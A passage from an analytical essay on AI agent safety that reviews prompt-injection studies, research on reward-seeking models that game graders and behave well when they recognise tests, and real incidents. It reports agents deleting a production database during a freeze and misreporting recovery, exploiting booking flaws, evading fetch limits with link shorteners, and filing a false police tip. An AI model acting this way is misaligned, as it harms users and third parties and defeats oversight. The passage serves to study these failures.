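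Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attack in 40% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 75%, with three other models in between. Sonnet never forwarded credentials such as passwords and never took a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. Its limits held for actions that are easy to name in advance but failed where the harm depended on context, such as which figure belonged in which document. The study does not show how Sonnet acquired those limits.

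Small changes of wording made a difference here too. In three cases with similar web pages, Sonnet checked other sources when the page gave it an order, but accepted false information that the page presented as fact. The software around the model may also matter, since Sonnet's overall rate was 48.6% with another agent framework, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks against leading models, so these figures are not estimates of how often an agent goes wrong in normal use.

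### What a penalty teaches

Transfer can also fail because training taught something other than what the developer intended. Suppose a program penalises an agent whenever a table is lost. The agent could learn to protect tables or to avoid whatever the program penalises. Both produce the same behaviour in training, but they may produce different behaviour on a shared drive with no such program.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader, the process that scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted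 honesty. The second set swapped these preferences. A model that follows its developers should be more honest after training on the first set, and a model that follows the grader should be more honest after training on the second.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

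These models were not released products, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have side effects. Training on either set of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because both sets contained so much about honesty. Across 14 other coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though by amounts that varied between tests.

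In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) give a general account of how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. They derive a reinforcement learning version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is proportional to the covariance between the trait and success. In their experiments with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed.

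In an example with invented numbers, half of an agent's attempts include reasoning about the grader. Those attempts avoid a penalty 90% of the time, and the others 70%. If each round of training keeps attempts in proportion to how often they avoid the penalty, the share that reason about the grader rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) = 56% after one round. If nothing else changes, it passes 90% by the tenth, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on such reasoning. A habit of checking before acting could spread in the same way, so the effect isn't always bad.

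Little of this applies to the drones and cars. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, and a small network that steers a car does neither. So good results in simulated control do not rule out reward-seeking in language agents.

Reward-seeking also appeared in the o3 run, which rewarded capability, so it isn't a problem only for margin objectives. When a program measures the true outcome, learning to seek reward and learning to keep a margin are less likely to produce different behavior. But on open-ended tasks, the penalty would often have to come from a rule or another model's score, which makes a difference more likely.

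Checks after training have much the same weakness. A reward-seeking model that recognises a test may behave well while the test lasts. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models identified the experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought was expected. A runtime filter, by contrast, blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent's reasons for taking it. But an agent can look for another way to get the same result, and some have done so in real systems.

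### Incidents

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. After the deletion, the agent incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored.

A developer could have defined this failure in advance. Deleting production data during a freeze is forbidden, and a program can usually recognise the command, so training could have penalised it. A database account without permission to delete would have prevented it. A test on a copy of the database, with a freeze in force, might have caught the fault, depending on how often the agent ignored such instructions, which one incident isn't enough to estimate.

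Sharma (August 2026) reported in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that a man in Australia had asked OpenClaw, running a Claude model, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked for.

Probably no one would have put "takes a stranger off a gym waiting list" in a failure set before it happened. A broader entry, such as changing another person's booking, would have covered it. But training on that entry would require a way to tell whose booking it was, and the request that cancels a stranger's place may look much like the one that cancels the user's own. To test for this behavior, testers could have given the agent any booking system, not necessarily a gym's, with a planted flaw and a full class, and seen whether it used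 the flaw.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal impact.

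According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police department's online form for tips about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

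In this case a failure set existed, but it did not include the failure that occurred. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A reversibility rule would have caught the tip without anyone having to foresee it, because it treats any content deliberately sent to an outside organisation as R4. It would also have stopped the agent from sending a harmless question to a shop.

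A rehearsal on saved copies of web pages would also have shown the model filling in forms, and nothing would have reached the police. But the incident itself happened during a test. Nobody has a simulator of the whole web, so testing an agent under realistic conditions can do real harm. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. That makes the tests safer but less like the work the agent will do.

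Reversibility helps less with the other cases. Downloading paid data may change nothing that anyone would need to undo, but the agent still had no permission to do it. Few people would think to write a rule against link shorteners before seeing an agent use one. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. Testers can create that situation by setting a task that the agent cannot finish within its limits, without foreseeing which workaround it might try.

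Anthropic also thinks that clearer limits in the task instructions might have prevented some of the failures. That is plausible for the police tip. But people often leave things out when they instruct agents, and a method that works only when instructions are complete will not help much with open-ended work.

### Rates, causes and other objectives

An incident proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often, because nobody publishes the number of similar tasks that went well. Detection also affects which incidents become known. The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip, and a similar message to an organisation that never traced it might not have become public.

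For one case, the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model had been told to attack a network and had internet access without its usual cyber safeguards, so this rate is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary work such as tidying a shared drive.

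The cause of an incident is hard to establish from its record. The agent's training may have rewarded finishing at any cost, the instructions may have been vague, or the agent may have mistaken a real system for a simulated one. Developers can test some of these explanations by editing the record and running the model again. In a September 2026 review of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so confusion about the setting cannot be the whole explanation. Such tests show how the model responds to its situation, but not which part of training caused that response.

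Trends in incidents are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, Anthropic should see fewer such incidents even if its models attempt these actions as often as before. A later fall in incidents could come from the classifier, better training or both.

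None of these incidents shows what an agent trained on another objective would have done. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a margin or tail objective and one without. The developer would then have to test both copies in closed replicas of real systems, on kinds of hazard that neither the training nor the failure list had covered. If failures were rare, the test would take many runs. For example, if the new objective halved a failure rate of one in 1,000, the developer would need about 47,000 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
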